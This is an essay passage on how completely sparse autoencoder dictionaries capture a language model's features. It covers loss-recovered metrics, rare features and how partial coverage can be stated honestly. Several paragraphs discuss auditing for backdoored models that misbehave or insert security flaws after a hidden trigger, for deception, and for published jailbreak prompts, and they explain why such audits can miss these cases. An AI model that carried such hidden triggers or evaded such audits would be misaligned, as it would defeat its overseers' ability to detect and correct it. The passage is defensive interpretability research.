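The strictest standard for a complete SAE explanation requires a dictionary entry for every feature in the model. Elhage and colleagues proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe as a possible safety strategy. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of the claim that models consist of features are probably untrue, in which case checking every feature may not be a good strategy. *Critiques of Interpretability* adds that risk often comes from high-level behaviours instead of individual features. Someone could inspect every entry for chemistry, persuasion and planning and still miss what a model can do by combining these abilities.

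Explained variance is easier to measure because it doesn't require a list of features. But a dictionary can score well on it while missing most of the features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. Explained variance also counts variance that the model doesn't use.

The third standard asks whether the model still behaves the same when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations at one layer. Many papers use the model's next-token prediction loss and report the result as

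loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% on this measure for their SAE with 16 million latents. Yet they also found that putting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

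The two results are compatible because setting the activations to zero raises the loss enormously. Suppose the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with zeros. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. The remaining 0.18 is small compared with 10, but language models improve so slowly with compute that lowering the loss by that much can take ten times as much compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute for this reason.

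The comparison doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of GPT-4's features. It also doesn't mean that GPT-4 with reconstructions behaves like a smaller model, because two models with the same average loss can fail on different tokens. KL divergence is a stricter test, since an improvement on one token can't cancel a mistake on another. The 10% figure also comes from replacing a single layer, and explaining the whole model would require replacing many.

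### Rare on average, important in an audit

All of these averages give rare features little weight. If an SAE completely loses a feature that occurs on one token in 10 million, and this raises the loss on each such token by 10, the average loss rises by one millionth, which no ordinary evaluation would detect.

Leaving out the tail of rare features is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how a model handles grammar or usually writes code can ignore features for street corners and obscure coffee shops. This is especially reasonable if α is well above zero, because rare features then make up a small share of all feature occurrences. But the measurements make it more likely that α is near zero, in which case the missing features are important together, even though each is still unimportant on average.

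An auditor might want to know which features are active when a model gives advice on chemical or biological weapons, when a user gets around its safety training, or when the model has learned to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger. Templeton and colleagues list these among the questions they would like to use features to answer. The last case is the hardest for an SAE, because the trigger might be a string of characters that never appears in ordinary text. The SAE could then have no examples from which to learn a latent for the trigger, however many latents it had.

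Muhamed and colleagues likewise argue that rare features matter for safety, fairness and medicine, and name deception as something specialised SAEs might detect. Templeton and colleagues see it as an advantage of dictionary learning that it can reveal things researchers did not think to look for, but an auditor who has to choose the domain in advance loses that advantage.

How often something occurs in training text also poorly predicts how often it will occur in use. A prompt that bypasses a model's safety training may be absent from the SAE's training data and then appear thousands of times a day after someone publishes it.

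But a rare cause may act through common features. A model that inserts a security flaw after seeing a secret phrase still has to write the flaw, and Templeton and colleagues found latents for insecure code and for deception in their existing SAEs. An auditor who monitored those latents might notice the behaviour without having one for the phrase. But this would work only if the model produced the behaviour during the audit, and the same latents are also active when the model merely discusses lying or insecure code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features.

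Whether the tail of rare features matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A feature's importance is how often it will occur in the setting of interest, multiplied by the harm of missing it. By that measure, most of the tail is probably unimportant, but inspecting the dictionary won't reveal the exceptions, because the missing features have no latents.

### Stating partial coverage

A claim of partial coverage can't honestly take the form "the dictionary contains 80% of the model's features" while nobody knows the total. It can say how often a concept must occur before it is likely to have a latent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the published results support a statement like this:

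At the middle layer, fewer than 300 latents per token explain at least 65% of the variance. An element, city, animal or food with a common single-word name has a 50% chance of having its own latent if it occurs slightly less than once in 11.7 million tokens of text similar to the training data. About 60% of London boroughs have a latent.

The last sentence is useful because it reports a known gap. The statement also specifies the layer and the kind of text, since the same dictionary might do much worse at other layers or on other kinds of text.

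An auditor would also need to know how much the dictionary's reconstructions change the model's output on the kinds of prompt under audit, both on average and in the worst cases. They would need to know whether the tests included new combinations of familiar concepts, and whether a dictionary trained on a randomised model would have passed the same tests.

A complete explanation should also state the size of the sample used to test it. If an auditor checks 10 million independent tokens and finds no serious reconstruction failure, the failure rate on that kind of text is probably below about one in 3.3 million, at 95% confidence. Related tokens occur in clusters, so the actual bound is weaker, and it doesn't apply to text chosen to cause a failure.

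Researchers should draw up the list of concepts before looking at the latents, because a list made from the latents they have already found would always show complete coverage.
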